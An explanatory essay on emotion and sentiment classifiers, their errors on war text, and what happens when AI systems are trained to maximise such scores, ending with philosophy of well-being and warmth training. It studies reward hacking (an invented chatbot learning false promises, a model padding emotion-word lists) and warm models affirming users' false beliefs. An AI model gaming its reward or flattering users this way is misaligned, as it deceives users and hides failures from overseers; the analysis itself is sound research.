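It isn't clear whose fear the label describes. A reporter who writes that an air strike killed 200 people hasn't said that she is afraid. The label could reflect the feelings of the people she interviewed, the likely reaction of her readers, or simply words such as "strike" and "killed". Only evidence of discriminant validity could show which, and Chandra and colleagues had no human labels to compare with the model's. The model's training data consisted of tweets, Reddit comments, students' accounts of their own feelings and television dialogue, not news reports.

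A sentiment model can label most messages neutral, even in partisan text about a war. Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram*, used an open sentiment model to score 87,617 English messages from eight pro-Israel and eight pro-Palestine channels. The model labelled about 64% neutral, 32% negative and 3.5% positive. Many of the messages were short news updates, which can report many deaths in unemotional language.

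The model also scored the two sides' messages about death differently. Among messages with words such as "killed" or "airstrike", it labelled 62% of the pro-Palestine ones negative and 45% of the pro-Israel ones. For messages with words about victims, such as "children" and "hospital", the figures were 58% and 35%. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues suggest that the pro-Israel channels more often reported their side's operations, while the pro-Palestine channels more often reported their side's losses. If so, the score depended partly on whether the writer's side had caused or suffered the deaths.

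A single attack could move the two sides' scores in opposite directions. On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel. Over the next week the negative share of pro-Israel messages rose from 30% to 45%, while the negative share of pro-Palestine messages, some of which came from channels aligned with Iran, fell from 31% to 22%. A system built to reduce negative messages would have counted the attack as a setback if it measured the pro-Israel messages and as progress if it measured the pro-Palestine ones.

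These percentages are estimates. Nobody checked the sentiment labels against human judgement on these messages, and another model, which was about 72% accurate, classified each message by the side it supported. The gaps are large enough that the general pattern probably holds, but the exact figures may be off.

### What the tests say about commercial services

The systems tested in these studies of war text were open models and prompted general language models. None was a ready-made sentiment service from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often those services fail on the same texts.

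Caution is still warranted because a model trained on product reviews was trained on few texts in which tone and stance conflict. Scores from the four services that Jung and colleagues compared also agreed far less on news stories than on film reviews, though the study didn't separate out stories about war.

A company could test a service on war text fairly cheaply by having people label a few hundred of its own messages for tone, stance and harm, then checking which of these the service's score tracks. The sample should include plenty of messages in which the three diverge, because when tone and stance match, a score that tracks tone will also look like a good measure of stance.

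### Asking about a named target

A developer can reply that much of this comes from asking for a general sentiment score. The developer can instead ask a current language model what the author thinks of Ukraine, or train a smaller model on examples of that specific task.

The best evidence for this reply comes from tweets about the 2020 US election. Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, had two people rate each tweet's stance towards Joe Biden or Donald Trump from −1 to 1. GPT-4 Omni's ratings correlated at 0.78 with theirs when the prompt named the candidate and asked for stance. It did worse when the prompt asked only for sentiment, especially on tweets that mentioned both men. On those tweets, scores from VADER, which counts emotional words and can't be told which candidate to rate, correlated at −0.10 with stance towards Biden.

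Training models on a few hundred labelled tweets about each candidate gave the best results. But for GPT-4 Omni, the advantage over a careful prompt with examples or reasoning steps was sometimes too small to distinguish from chance. Griswold and colleagues therefore suggest that training may matter less for newer models.

The gains on war text were also large. With the tweets translated into English, Llama 2 had an average F1 of about 0.40 before training and 0.73 after it. GPT-4 rose from about 0.50 to 0.58 when the prompt included background on the war and how each side talks about it. But even the best models were weaker on neutral tweets than on positive or negative ones, and nearly all the models did worse in Polish, where they labelled many positive tweets as negative.

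Higher accuracy doesn't always mean fewer serious mistakes. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues compared three methods of detecting stance on 736 Telegram messages, of which 506 took a side. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how many of those 506 each method assigned to the opposing side.

| Method | Labels correct | Assigned to the opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of weighted keywords | 60.6% | 60 of 506 |
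| General model given the three labels | 64.5% | 30 of 506 |
| Model trained on labelled messages | 72.1% | 44 of 506 |

The trained model was the most accurate, but it mistook one side for the other more often than the general model did. The general model tended to label messages "neutral" when the signs were weak, so it missed many partisan messages but seldom assigned them to the wrong side. The trained model is probably better for estimating how many messages support each side, but the general model might be safer in a system that removes messages or reports the people who wrote them.

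A stance detector has to understand a message's argument, which keyword lists can miss. One message said that aid was piling up undelivered at a crossing into Gaza, blamed the United Nations and Hamas, and called the humanitarian crisis manufactured. The annotator labelled it pro-Israel. The keyword method labelled it pro-Palestine because it mentioned Gaza and a crisis, and the lists had no entry for its argument. But one annotator assigned all 736 labels, so a second annotator might have agreed with the keyword method on some of the apparent errors.

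A developer who names the target also has to define the question. Chandra and colleagues had several models classify articles as left, right or centre, and deliberately gave the prompted models no definitions of those terms. On a scale from −1 for left to 1 for right, a version of BERT gave the BBC's coverage of Israel and Hamas an average of 0.35 and DeepSeek gave it −0.31, so someone using only one of them would have seen a clear lean and missed the disagreement.

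Even a correct answer about stance may not tell a developer about harm. If the developer asks how far each of the four invented sentences supports the army, the battle report scores highest again. To find out about harm, the developer has to ask about the event: who got hurt, how many, and whether the text reports more violence or less. A current language model could probably answer all of these questions for the four sentences.

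Real reports are harder to classify because they often leave out deaths. An army spokesman may announce that "the area is now secure" after a battle in which nobody died or after a massacre. The tone is calm and the stance is clear in both cases, so a system would need information from outside the text to tell them apart.

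## What happens when a system is trained to raise the score

A classifier that gives the wrong score to one message in a hundred is a minor problem for a company that only reads the scores. It can be a serious problem if the company trains a chatbot on them, because the chatbot learns to repeat whatever earned a high score by mistake. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system raises its reward in ways that don't serve the purpose people chose the reward for. Two writers argued about a version of this problem years before most of the experiments, using recognized happiness as the reward.

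### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted machines more intelligent than people to love people. His *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had done, and unhappiness would discourage it. He preferred this to laws for robots because laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

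Hibbard warned of one loophole in his own plan. Reducing the machine's values to a single number, such as average happiness, could reward it for causing the deaths of unhappy people. The phone company whose average score rose when half its Japanese-speaking customers left had a mild version of this problem. Hibbard wanted the machine to be like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it's needed.

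Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, raised a different objection in a 2006 draft book chapter. A network that has learned to recognize smiling faces might also count a tiny picture of a smiley-face as one. He asked whether a superintelligence that got its reward from such a network would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley-faces.

Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that even simple networks can learn to tell a smiley-face from a human face. He also thought the scenario contradicted itself, since the machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to make this easy distinction.

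Hibbard was right about the recognizer. A developer who thinks of smiley-faces can add them to the training pictures with the label "not happy", and a current image model can easily distinguish an emoji from a photograph. But the scenario isn't contradictory, because a system can distinguish two things and still receive the same reward for both. Similarly, a salesman paid per signature earns the same commission from a friend doing him a favour as from a real customer, even if he can tell which is which.

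Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* similarly distinguishes noticing that two pictures differ from deciding whether a new picture counts as a smile. If the training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts only human smiles fits all of them, and so does a rule that also counts smiley-faces. A more intelligent machine may understand the difference better, but the pictures don't determine which rule its reward follows.

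Yudkowsky supports this by counting the ways to sort pictures into smiles and everything else. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels can take $2^{65{,}536}$ forms, so there are $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways to sort them. Each new training picture rules out half of the remaining ways, but any realistic training set still leaves an astronomical number. The same count applies to recognizing cats, which networks do very well after a limited number of examples because their design and training favor some rules over others. The count therefore shows only that success on the training pictures can't guarantee success on very different ones, which a powerful system rewarded for high scores may produce.

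Even a perfect smile detector wouldn't reliably detect happiness, because people can smile without being happy. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that wires people's faces into permanent smiles. A more ordinary example is a shop robot that tells jokes to customers who came for a refund.

By 2006 Hibbard had revised his plan so that the recognizer would keep learning what happiness looks like, with people's agreement as its reinforcement. Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that he saw no relevant difference, because once a superintelligence had made enough smiley-faces, they would outweigh people's frantic frowns. The revision deserves more credit than that, since continued correction can fix errors that people notice in time, as long as they are free to object. It fails if the system can influence the people whose agreement it needs.

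Nobody can test this argument at galactic scale, but researchers can train a system on a score and check whether what they care about also improves.

### The usual training objective

Developers usually train a language model to earn a high score without changing too much. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives reply $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability after training, and $s(y)$ the reply's score. Training tries to maximize

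$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,s(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model favors replies that the original would rarely have given. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. A high β keeps the model close to the original, which already writes sensible language.

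The best possible solution is the original probability times an exponential of the score, divided by a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

To see why, substitute this into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The last sum is another divergence, which can't be negative and is 0 only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the objective is highest there. Real training only approximates this solution.

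Because of the exponential, the effect of training depends heavily on β. If one reply scores 0.39 higher than another, training at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply by about 2.2, while training at β = 0.1 multiplies them by about 49.

### How a rare reply takes over

Suppose a customer asks an internet provider's chatbot when the connection will be back. The chatbot has three possible replies, and the company scores each by the sentiment of the customer's next message. A reply's true value is how much it helps the customer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

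| Reply | Original probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest estimate | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| An honest estimate and an offer to text when the line is back | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| A false promise that it will be back in five minutes | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

Customers are delighted by the promise because they haven't yet found out that it's false. The formula gives these results for three values of β:

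| | Original | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Estimate and text | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| False promise | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| **Mean score** | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| **Mean true value** | 0.623 | 0.625 | 0.571 | 0.264 |

With a little training, the chatbot helps customers very slightly more, because its offers to send a text increase more than its false promises do. With more training, false promises come to dominate its replies. The mean score rises throughout, so a manager watching only that score would think the chatbot was steadily improving.

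As β falls, the mean true value rises only while score and true value are positively correlated among the replies the chatbot currently gives. At the start that correlation is 0.27, so the score is a reasonable guide. But training changes the mix of replies, and the correlation falls to −0.12 at β = 0.5 and −0.96 at β = 0.1.

Testing the score before training might not reveal this. A random sample of 100 replies from the original chatbot has a 37% chance of containing no false promises. The score ranks the other two kinds of reply correctly, so in such a sample it would correlate perfectly with true value.

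### Loopholes in two experiments

The first experiment trained chatbots on people's reactions to them. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies, then used them to train new chatbots. The reward combined several signals, including the sentiment of the user's messages, the length of the conversation and the number of times the user typed "ha". The chatbot could also earn a point by asking questions, regardless of how the user responded.

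A chatbot trained without the divergence penalty asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many of its questions were nonsense, such as "where did you say to me?" Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite, presumably because people had responded well to those traits in the collected conversations.

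The second loophole appeared in a system that recognizes emotions in video. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let their model name emotions freely and rewarded it for matching the words human annotators had chosen. The accuracy measure ignored extra synonyms, so adding them did not lower the score, while a word for another emotion might match the annotators' list. The model learned to produce long lists of emotion words.

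The accuracy score rose from 62.5 to 68.4 out of 100, and most of that gain remained after the researchers stopped the lists. So a system can exploit a loophole and become better at its task in the same training run. Someone who saw only the score couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the loophole and how much from better performance at the task.

The chatbot's nonsense and the overlong list were both easy to spot. The false promise in the invented example is harder to notice because it reads like good service.

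### Higher scores, and who judges the result

A sentiment score is easy to raise. In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024), Anand and Getzen used a sentiment classifier to reward GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, for writing positive text. Its mean sentiment score on new prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80. The model's weights hardly changed, and the parts associated with words such as "useless" and "horrendous" remained. When the researchers amplified the most negative of those parts tenfold, the score fell to 0.43. This fits the formula above, in which training changes how often a model gives each reply without removing any reply it could give before.

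The experiment shows that training can raise a sentiment score, but not that anyone would prefer the new text. In the chatbot study, ninety paid workers talked to the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The trained chatbots drew more positive reactions than the original model, by the measures used as rewards, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues think the rewards left out part of what makes a good conversation.

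When the researchers trained a separate chatbot on each reward signal, the one trained on user sentiment still had the highest total rating, 15.4 out of 35. The one trained on users' explicit votes got 13.0, probably because people rarely voted. The margins of error overlap and all the chatbots rated poorly, so this is only modest evidence that sentiment is a useful signal where better ones are scarce.

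An earlier experiment, reported in *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018), succeeded more clearly. The researchers showed 28 people 334 drawings by a sketching program and recorded their faces with a webcam. They then trained the program to produce drawings likely to evoke more amusement and contentment, and less sadness and concentration. Its cats acquired larger, smiling faces with whiskers, and its rhinoceroses looked more like rhinoceroses. In a double-blind test that used a different measure from the reward, people chose the new drawings over the original program's 62% of the time (2,843 to 1,770).

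The facial data were still noisy, because people smiled at the idea of a computer drawing or at their own faces on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Those smiles may not have favored one drawing over another. The program also learned from a fixed set of reactions, and it modified drawings that the original program could already produce, so it had few opportunities to find strange ways of making people smile. A robot that could do anything to get a smile would have many more opportunities.

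Hiring people is expensive, so a developer may want software to play the users too. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Tencent had a language model play people with problems such as academic stress or a quarrel. Each simulated user had a personality, a goal and a hidden intention, and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The final score was the reward used to train a small chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The chatbot's average score on a test with simulated users rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model.

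Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in emotion through explicit reasoning about the user and the conversation. A developer can therefore read why a score changed, but the reasoning doesn't show that a real person would have felt the same. By default, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing, so a reply that it overrated in training could also score well in the test.

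The researchers also made a more reserved version of the simulated user, which revealed less and accepted fewer of the chatbot's approaches. They trained and tested chatbots with both versions. These are the scores for chatbots that wrote out their reasoning before each reply:

| Users in training | Tested on ordinary users | Tested on reserved users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Reserved | 66.4 | 44.7 |

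The chatbot trained on ordinary users did better with both kinds of simulated user, so it had learned more than how to please one of them. The improvement also carried over to casual conversation, where its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. But its results depended heavily on how forthcoming the users were, and many real customers are reserved.

Chatbots trained without written reasoning tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you". One of them still scored 61.7, more than four times the original score. Some of that gain may come from simulated users being easier to reassure than real ones. Wang and colleagues point out that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. This correlation is useful evidence about the conversations in which it was measured, but training can weaken or reverse it, as the false promise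 shows.

### Emotion as one part of the reward

A score can also supplement a direct measure of success. This is useful when success is rare, because a system that hardly ever succeeds gets little information about which actions helped.

Deshpande and Fleisig (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in text games, where a player finds ingredients and cooks a meal. Game text often hints at how things are going. In one adventure game, a player who jumps into a river learns that both ankles are broken, which is a bad sign even if the game takes away no points. The researchers therefore added a small sentiment reward to the game's own:

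$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{game}} + 0.1 \times \text{sentiment}$$

Researchers tested several sentiment classifiers, with and without the points the game gives for intermediate steps. The table shows each system's highest game score in training, excluding the sentiment reward.

| Source of the sentiment reward | With intermediate points | Final points only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| TextBlob | 0.3 | 0.0 |
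| BERT trained on film reviews | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| BERT trained on winning and losing games | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| BERT trained on players' chat | 3.0 | Not reported |

The sentiment reward helped only when the classifier was good enough and the game also gave points along the way. With TextBlob as the classifier, the system did much worse than with no sentiment reward. The best classifier had learned from winning and losing games, so its "sentiment" score was closer to a prediction of victory. Giving sentiment more weight made the system do worse because it drew the system away from its goal. The test used only ten games, so the exact differences may not hold elsewhere.

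McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used a physical sign of stress instead of text. Four people drove a simulated car through a maze while a sensor on one finger measured their pulse. The pulse wave narrows when people are startled or anxious, and it did so before one driver hit a wall. The researchers trained a network to predict this response from the driver's view, then used the prediction to reward a self-driving car for avoiding stressful situations:

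$$\hat r = \lambda\, r_{\text{task}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{calm}}$$

Intermediate values of λ, such as 0.25, worked best. The car learned faster than it did from the task reward alone and crashed less during training. It also did better than a car rewarded for keeping its distance from walls, so the pulse predictions probably reflected more than distance from the walls. But when calm was weighted too heavily, the car made only minimal movements, which kept it calm but didn't get it through the maze.

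Microsoft Research's *Toward Emotionally Intelligent Artificial Intelligence* presents this work as part of an effort to make machines more general, more efficient and better aligned with human values. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that predicted stress can help a simulated car learn to avoid collisions. Stress was useful there because it was an early sign of a crash, which the researchers could also measure directly.

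### What Hume AI says about training on expression

Hume AI advises developers to fine-tune models, such as an AI tutor, on measures of expression. In *Emotional intelligence for any application*, as it stood in April 2024, the company also described its own voice assistant as learning from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". This is close to Hibbard's proposal, but for a voice assistant instead of a superintelligence.

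Contrary Research's *Hume AI*, a profile of the company, calls the technique "reinforcement learning from human expression" and says it improves a model's output according to the preferred qualities of human voices. That could be a different reward from one based on users' reactions, which is high when the user sounds happy. A reward for preferred vocal qualities is high when the system's own voice sounds right, which can happen even if its answers are useless.

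Hume AI itself calls the reward signal the bottleneck in *Emotional intelligence is a training time property not a prompt*. The company says the reward must reflect how people perceive the audio in each turn, including whether the delivery suited the moment and whether the reply acknowledged what the user's voice conveyed. It considers such a reward much harder to build than one for completing a booking.

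These statements give an aim and a name for the method, but not the reward formula, how strongly training penalizes change, or how much users' satisfaction rose. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the training makes users happier or only makes them sound happier. Hume AI now also sells evaluations by trained human raters, which could be a partly independent check if the raters judge something other than the expressions used as the reward.

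### Penalties, extra measures and human checks

The divergence penalty clearly helped in the chatbot study. Among the chatbots trained on the combined reward, the best one with the penalty had a total rating of 14.7 out of 35, compared with 11.9 for the one that asked nonsensical questions. But the penalty doesn't detect false promises. It discourages any reply the original model rarely gave, good or bad, so a high β also limits how much the model can improve. In the invented example, the highest mean true value at any β is about 0.626, barely above the original 0.623.

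A developer who knows about a loophole can penalize it directly. Lian and colleagues multiplied the emotion recognizer's reward by a factor that shrank as its list grew longer than the annotators' list. One version divided the annotators' number of words by the model's, so eight words where the annotators had chosen two would earn a quarter of the usual reward. All three versions stopped the long lists and lowered accuracy by less than one point, from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1. The strictest version caused problems with the reward during training, so they preferred the milder ones.

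Adding measures had mixed results. Lian and colleagues got better results when they rewarded both accuracy and correct formatting than when they rewarded accuracy alone, but combining all five of their rewards made the results worse. They think the rewards interfered with one another. In the text games and the driving experiment, the emotion score helped when it accompanied a direct measure of the task.

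An extra measure needs to catch the first one's mistakes. A second sentiment service would probably also give a high score to the customer who believes the false promise, but a record of whether customers have to contact the company again would not. If that record gives the three replies scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0, and the company averages these with the sentiment scores, then at β = 0.1 the chatbot would make the false promise about once in 450 conversations. The mean true value would be 0.68 instead of 0.264.

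Another option is to reward a system for reaching a particular level of emotion instead of the highest possible one. In *Play with Emotion*, Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022) did this in a racing game, where a program earned more reward the closer its estimated excitement was to that of expert players. If the target is 0.6, an excitement of 0.6 earns the full reward of 1, and an excitement of 0.9 earns 0.49. This removes the incentive to push emotion to an extreme, but someone has to choose the target, and errors in the estimate remain. Barthet and colleagues wanted to model players' emotions, not to prevent reward hacking, so their results don't show how well this approach would prevent it.

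Human checks are most useful after training has begun, because training makes high-scoring mistakes more common. The original chatbot makes one false promise in 100 replies, but after training at β = 0.1, a sample of ten replies would contain about six. If the company gives the false promise a score of 0 and trains the original chatbot again, the mean true value rises to 0.70. The company would have to keep checking, since the new training could favor another rare reply.

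The checks also have to measure something the reward missed. In the chatbot study, quality ratings showed that the conversations hadn't improved, even though reactions were more positive. But customers would give high ratings right after the false promise, so the company would have to ask them again an hour later, when they know whether their internet is back.

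## Whether positive emotion is the right thing to pursue

A customer who believes a chatbot's false promise really is delighted for a few minutes, and a perfect measure of her emotion would give the promise a high score. So even a company with a flawless classifier has to decide whether its system should pursue positive emotion. That depends partly on what makes a person's life go well.

### Three accounts of what is good for a person

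Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, and philosophers still use his division.

*Hedonists* hold that only pleasant experience is good for a person in itself, and only unpleasant experience is bad. They count the whole of a life. With $p(t)$ for how pleasant a moment is, $u(t)$ for how unpleasant it is, and $T$ for the length of the life, a person's well-being is

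$$W = \int_0^T \big(p(t) - u(t)\big)\,dt$$

A hedonist would want a system to maximize this total, not the customer's mood at the end of a chat. Suppose that, compared with an honest estimate, the false promise makes her feel 0.4 points better for five minutes and then 0.4 points worse for the next two hours. She gains 2 point-minutes and loses 48, so her total is 46 lower.

On the second account, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The customer wanted to know when she could work again, and the promise didn't give her that knowledge, even while she was smiling. Some wants rest on mistakes. A thirsty man may want to drink from a glass because he doesn't know it contains petrol. Many philosophers therefore count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed. A system built on this view would treat emotion as a clue to whether people got what they wanted.

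A related view identifies well-being with life satisfaction, a person's own judgement of how their life is going. Satisfying a preference doesn't always change that judgement. In one of Parfit's examples, you meet a stranger with a serious illness, hope she recovers and never hear of her again. If she does recover, your preference is satisfied, but your satisfaction with your life hasn't changed. Most people find it hard to believe that her recovery made your life better, which is a problem for the simplest preference theories.

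The third account is an *objective list* of goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, which benefit people even if they don't enjoy or want them. Most such lists include pleasure, so a system that maximized only positive emotion would pursue one good, possibly at the expense of the rest. The obvious worry is who chooses the list, since a company that decides its customers need more knowledge than they asked for will at least annoy them.

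The accounts disagree most clearly about a deception that is never discovered. Suppose a chatbot tells an amateur novelist that her bad manuscript is a masterpiece. She never shows it to anyone else and remains proud of it until she dies. If the lie left her happier overall, a hedonist has to say it was good for her. But she wanted to write a good novel, and she didn't. She also lacks an achievement and has a false belief about something she cared about, both of which make her life worse on most objective-list accounts.

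### The case for pleasure and the experience machine

The best argument for hedonism starts from how little justification we need for seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Nobody needs a further reason to want a migraine to stop. It's less clear that other supposed goods are worth having without enjoyment. For example, it's hard to see what two people get from a friendship that neither ever enjoys. A hedonist can also explain why we value friendship and knowledge so highly, since both usually make life more pleasant.

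Hedonism also handles a case that is difficult for preference theories. A woman who has learned to expect very little may truthfully say that she has everything she wants, yet feel miserable most of the day. A system that tracked how she felt would detect that something was wrong.

Robert Nozick gave the standard objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. You would believe it was all real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to feel as if we do. If only experience mattered to us, we'd have no reason to refuse.

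Hedonists reply that the refusal may show attachment to the life we already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their lives so far inside such a machine, then asked whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, and half did when he told them that in reality they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

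This weakens Nozick's argument, because people who cared mainly about reality should have left. But it doesn't show that hedonism is right. About half the students were willing to leave a familiar life for one they knew nothing about, which is strange if experience is all that matters to them. A hedonist can reply that people sometimes want things that aren't good for them, so no survey of choices will settle the question.

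A company doesn't have to settle this question either, because some of its customers would refuse the experience machine and haven't agreed to let a chatbot keep them happy with falsehoods.

### Feeling good and judging that life is good

Psychologists can measure how people feel from moment to moment and how satisfied they are with their lives, and the two are related but distinct. In *Discriminant Validity of Well-Being Measures*, Lucas, Diener and Suh (1996) used Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix and found that life satisfaction could be separated from both pleasant and unpleasant feeling.

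The difference between how people feel and how they judge their lives affects practical conclusions. Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily survey of Americans in *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being*. People with higher incomes rated their lives more highly all the way up the income scale, but they reported better feelings the previous day only up to about $75,000 a year. Income and education were more closely tied to how people judged their lives, while loneliness and caring for a sick relative were more closely tied to how they felt.

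Part of that gap came from the questions. Killingsworth (2021) collected about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who rated how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. Their feelings kept improving with income well beyond $75,000. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed the data and found the plateau only among the least happy people. They concluded that Kahneman and Deaton's yes-or-no questions couldn't distinguish degrees of happiness, because most people already gave the happiest answers. Similarly, a classifier whose confidence is already near 1 for a pleasant remark can't score a joyful one much higher.

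So the two kinds of well-being are related to money more similarly than researchers first thought, but pursuing one would still mean spending a day differently from pursuing the other. In *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) asked 909 employed women in Texas to reconstruct the previous day and rate how they had felt during each activity. Looking after their children ranked below cooking, shopping and watching television. An assistant that planned their evenings to maximize momentary feeling would have suggested more television and less time looking after their children. Few parents would accept this as advice about what matters in their lives, though it might be good advice for a particularly tiring day.

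The relation between emotion and life satisfaction also varies by country. When Kuppens, Realo and Diener (2008) compared 46 countries, unpleasant emotions were more strongly linked to lower life satisfaction in individualistic societies than in collectivist ones. Even if a classifier measured emotion perfectly, the same score would therefore imply different levels of life satisfaction in different countries.

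### Grief, fear and anger

Suppose a chatbot detects that a man whose wife died last week is sad, and it tries to cheer him up with jokes and video clips whenever he mentions her. Many people would think this wrong even if it worked. Grief is a *fitting* response to her death, meaning that the loss really is as bad as it feels to him.

An emotion can be fitting without being useful. Hedonists can welcome an unpleasant emotion if it prevents worse ones later, but if a man's grief for a woman he loved does nothing for him, they have to regard it as purely bad. An objective-list theorist, who thinks some things are good for people whether or not they bring pleasure, can say that grieving is part of having loved her.

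Fear is easier to defend as useful. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) studied a woman known as SM, who had lost the use of her amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. She handled snakes out of curiosity and laughed as she walked through a haunted house. Attackers had held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint. She lived in a poor area with a lot of crime, which partly explains the attacks, but the researchers thought her inability to detect and avoid threats had also contributed.

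People sometimes want to be angry too. Tamir, Mitchell and Gross (2008) found that students who expected to play a confrontational computer game preferred to prepare with activities likely to make them angry, and that anger improved their performance in that game but not in one about serving customers. Tamir and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,324 students in eight countries. Those who felt close to how they wanted to feel were more satisfied with their lives, even when they wanted to feel unpleasant emotions. This is only a correlation, and satisfied people may want to feel what they already feel.

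Philosophers disagree about whether anger is the right response to injustice. Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that it can be, even when it makes matters worse for the angry person. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that anger usually includes a wish for payback, which repairs nothing. But she too would want the victim to protest, and a system that calms people down may prevent that. If a warehouse worker writes that her manager has locked the fire exits, a chatbot rewarded for lowering anger would score well by soothing her, when it should help her report him.

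In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, Alan Cowen of Hume AI says he wants algorithms to make people happier "in the long run", and asks whether a machine may purposely elicit negative emotions as a means to an end. The answer must sometimes be yes, since smoke alarms do this. He also suggests that a social media feed should treat anger as a sign that something is wrong instead of a sign of engagement. That is a sensible use of the score, but deciding how the feed should respond is harder, because it can lower the anger by fixing its cause or by distracting people from it.

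A system can't work out how to respond to someone's fear from a score alone. A person in a burning house and a person looking at a harmless spider may be equally frightened, and a perfect measure of fear would give them the same number. To respond well, the system also has to know whether the person is in danger.

### Chatbots trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a chatbot to be kind and reassuring makes it less accurate, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. A company might hope that such a chatbot would make people feel better without getting worse in other ways. The study first appeared as a preprint in July 2025, and the latest version appeared in *Nature* on 29 April 2026.

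The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style and trained five language models on the results. They told GPT-4o to use caring language and validate users' feelings while preserving every fact. The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were, in percentage points.

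| Questions | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All questions, adjusted for model and task | 7.43 |
| With a message saying the user is sad | 11.9 |
| With a message expressing deference to the model | 5.24 |
| With the user stating a false belief | 11 |

The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, so an increase of 7.43 points is substantial. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but that can't be typical because the average is below 10.

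Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. In the article's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Sadness significantly widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models, but anger and happiness didn't, so the users most in need of careful help got the largest drop in accuracy.

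Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals, or better. All the warm models except the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

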